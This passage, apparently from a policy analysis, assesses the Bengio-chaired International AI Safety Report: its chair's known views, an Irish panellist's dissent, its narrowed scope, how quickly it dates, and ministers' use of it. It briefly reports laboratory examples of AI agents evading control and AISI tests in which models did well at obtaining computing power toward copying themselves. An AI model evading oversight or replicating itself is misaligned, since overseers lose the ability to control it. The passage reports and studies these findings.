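Bengio had signed both open letters of spring 2023 before the government gave him final say over the text. He has remained an advocate. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told diplomats in September 2026 that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". A sceptic could reasonably doubt that he would give opposing evidence its full weight.

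In Bengio's favour, his opinions were public, so readers could allow for them, and he did not write alone. The writing group for the first full edition included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who studies exaggerated claims about AI with Narayanan, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The passages on loss of control begin with the experts who find it implausible. A chair with no known opinion would have looked more neutral, but few people with Bengio's standing in the field had kept their views private by late 2023.

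The closest criticism to this on record came from a member of the report's own panel, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, whose dissent was printed in the interim report. He found its tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) reports that Seoighe later described himself as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, so he may have been speaking for others too. None of the other 31 panel members recorded a dissent, though it would have been easier to comment privately on a draft. The next edition stated near the start that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications", perhaps in response to him.

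The report's scope has also drawn objections. Every edition covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on the most advanced systems. Bengio gave lack of time as one reason for leaving systems built for one task out of the interim report, though he acknowledged that they can cause biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice. Seoighe asked for more on education, democracy and human rights.

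The first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second dropped all four as separate subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues argued that a careful review helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel could deal with the wider effects. The panel has begun to do so, and its preliminary report covers human rights, child safety and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This division of labour is sensible, but it moves the Bletchley report away from some of the harms with the best evidence. Wendy Hall complained in 2023 that the government had focused too narrowly on one aspect of AI, and her criticism fits the second edition better than the first.

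The report's rules forbid policy recommendations. This made it easier for governments as different as those of China, Britain and Saudi Arabia to nominate experts, and it respects the principle that ministers, not scientists, decide how cautious to be. The IPCC does not make recommendations either, but it compares the cost and effect of different ways to cut emissions. The AI report describes safeguards and their limits but gives no comparable figures, largely because nobody has them. It leaves ministers with what Bengio's team calls the *evidence dilemma*: measures taken early may prove useless, but by the time there is proof, it may be too late to act.

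The most damaging criticism is that each edition goes out of date quickly. McLean had told the Lords that things in this field went out of date as fast as people could write them down. The team finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results for o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note warning readers that AI had gained abilities since the team assessed the risks.

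Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single yearly report could not keep up, and the autumn updates were a response to this. The updates helped, but the problem returned with the second edition, which used evidence published before December 2025. According to that edition, AI agents reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. GO-Science's figure for February 2026, the month the edition came out, was about 12 hours. The standards differ, since GO-Science's source counted a task if the model succeeded only half the time, but an official would plan differently depending on which figure they had.

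The report's explanations have stayed useful for longer than its measurements. The UN panel was able to apply the three conditions for loss of control to an incident that happened months after the second edition, even though that edition's examples of agents evading control came mostly from laboratories. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. That schedule would be too slow for tracking what AI can do, but it might suit the slower-moving question of why control fails.

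### Use by British ministers

Three British ministers have written forewords to the report. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan hoped the interim report would be "a valuable input" to difficult policy choices. Peter Kyle and his French counterpart presented the next edition as a global reference point, and in 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the report an essential tool for policymakers. In her reply to the Lords committee, Donelan had also cited the project as part of the government's work on AI risk. All this praise comes from the government that commissioned the report and paid for the secretariat. It is much harder to find a British law, budget or decision that ministers publicly based on one of its findings.

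Officials may have used the report in ways that left no record. AISI staff handled the drafts and DSIT's chief scientific adviser sat on the panel, so officials could have learned a good deal from the process before anything was published. The government also expected panel members to promote the findings in their own countries.

The report has also drawn on evidence from government. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues used AISI's tests of two models on the steps a system would need to take to copy itself. The models did well at obtaining computing power and were less consistent at the other steps. That passage does not provide an independent check on AISI's work, because the measurements are AISI's own.
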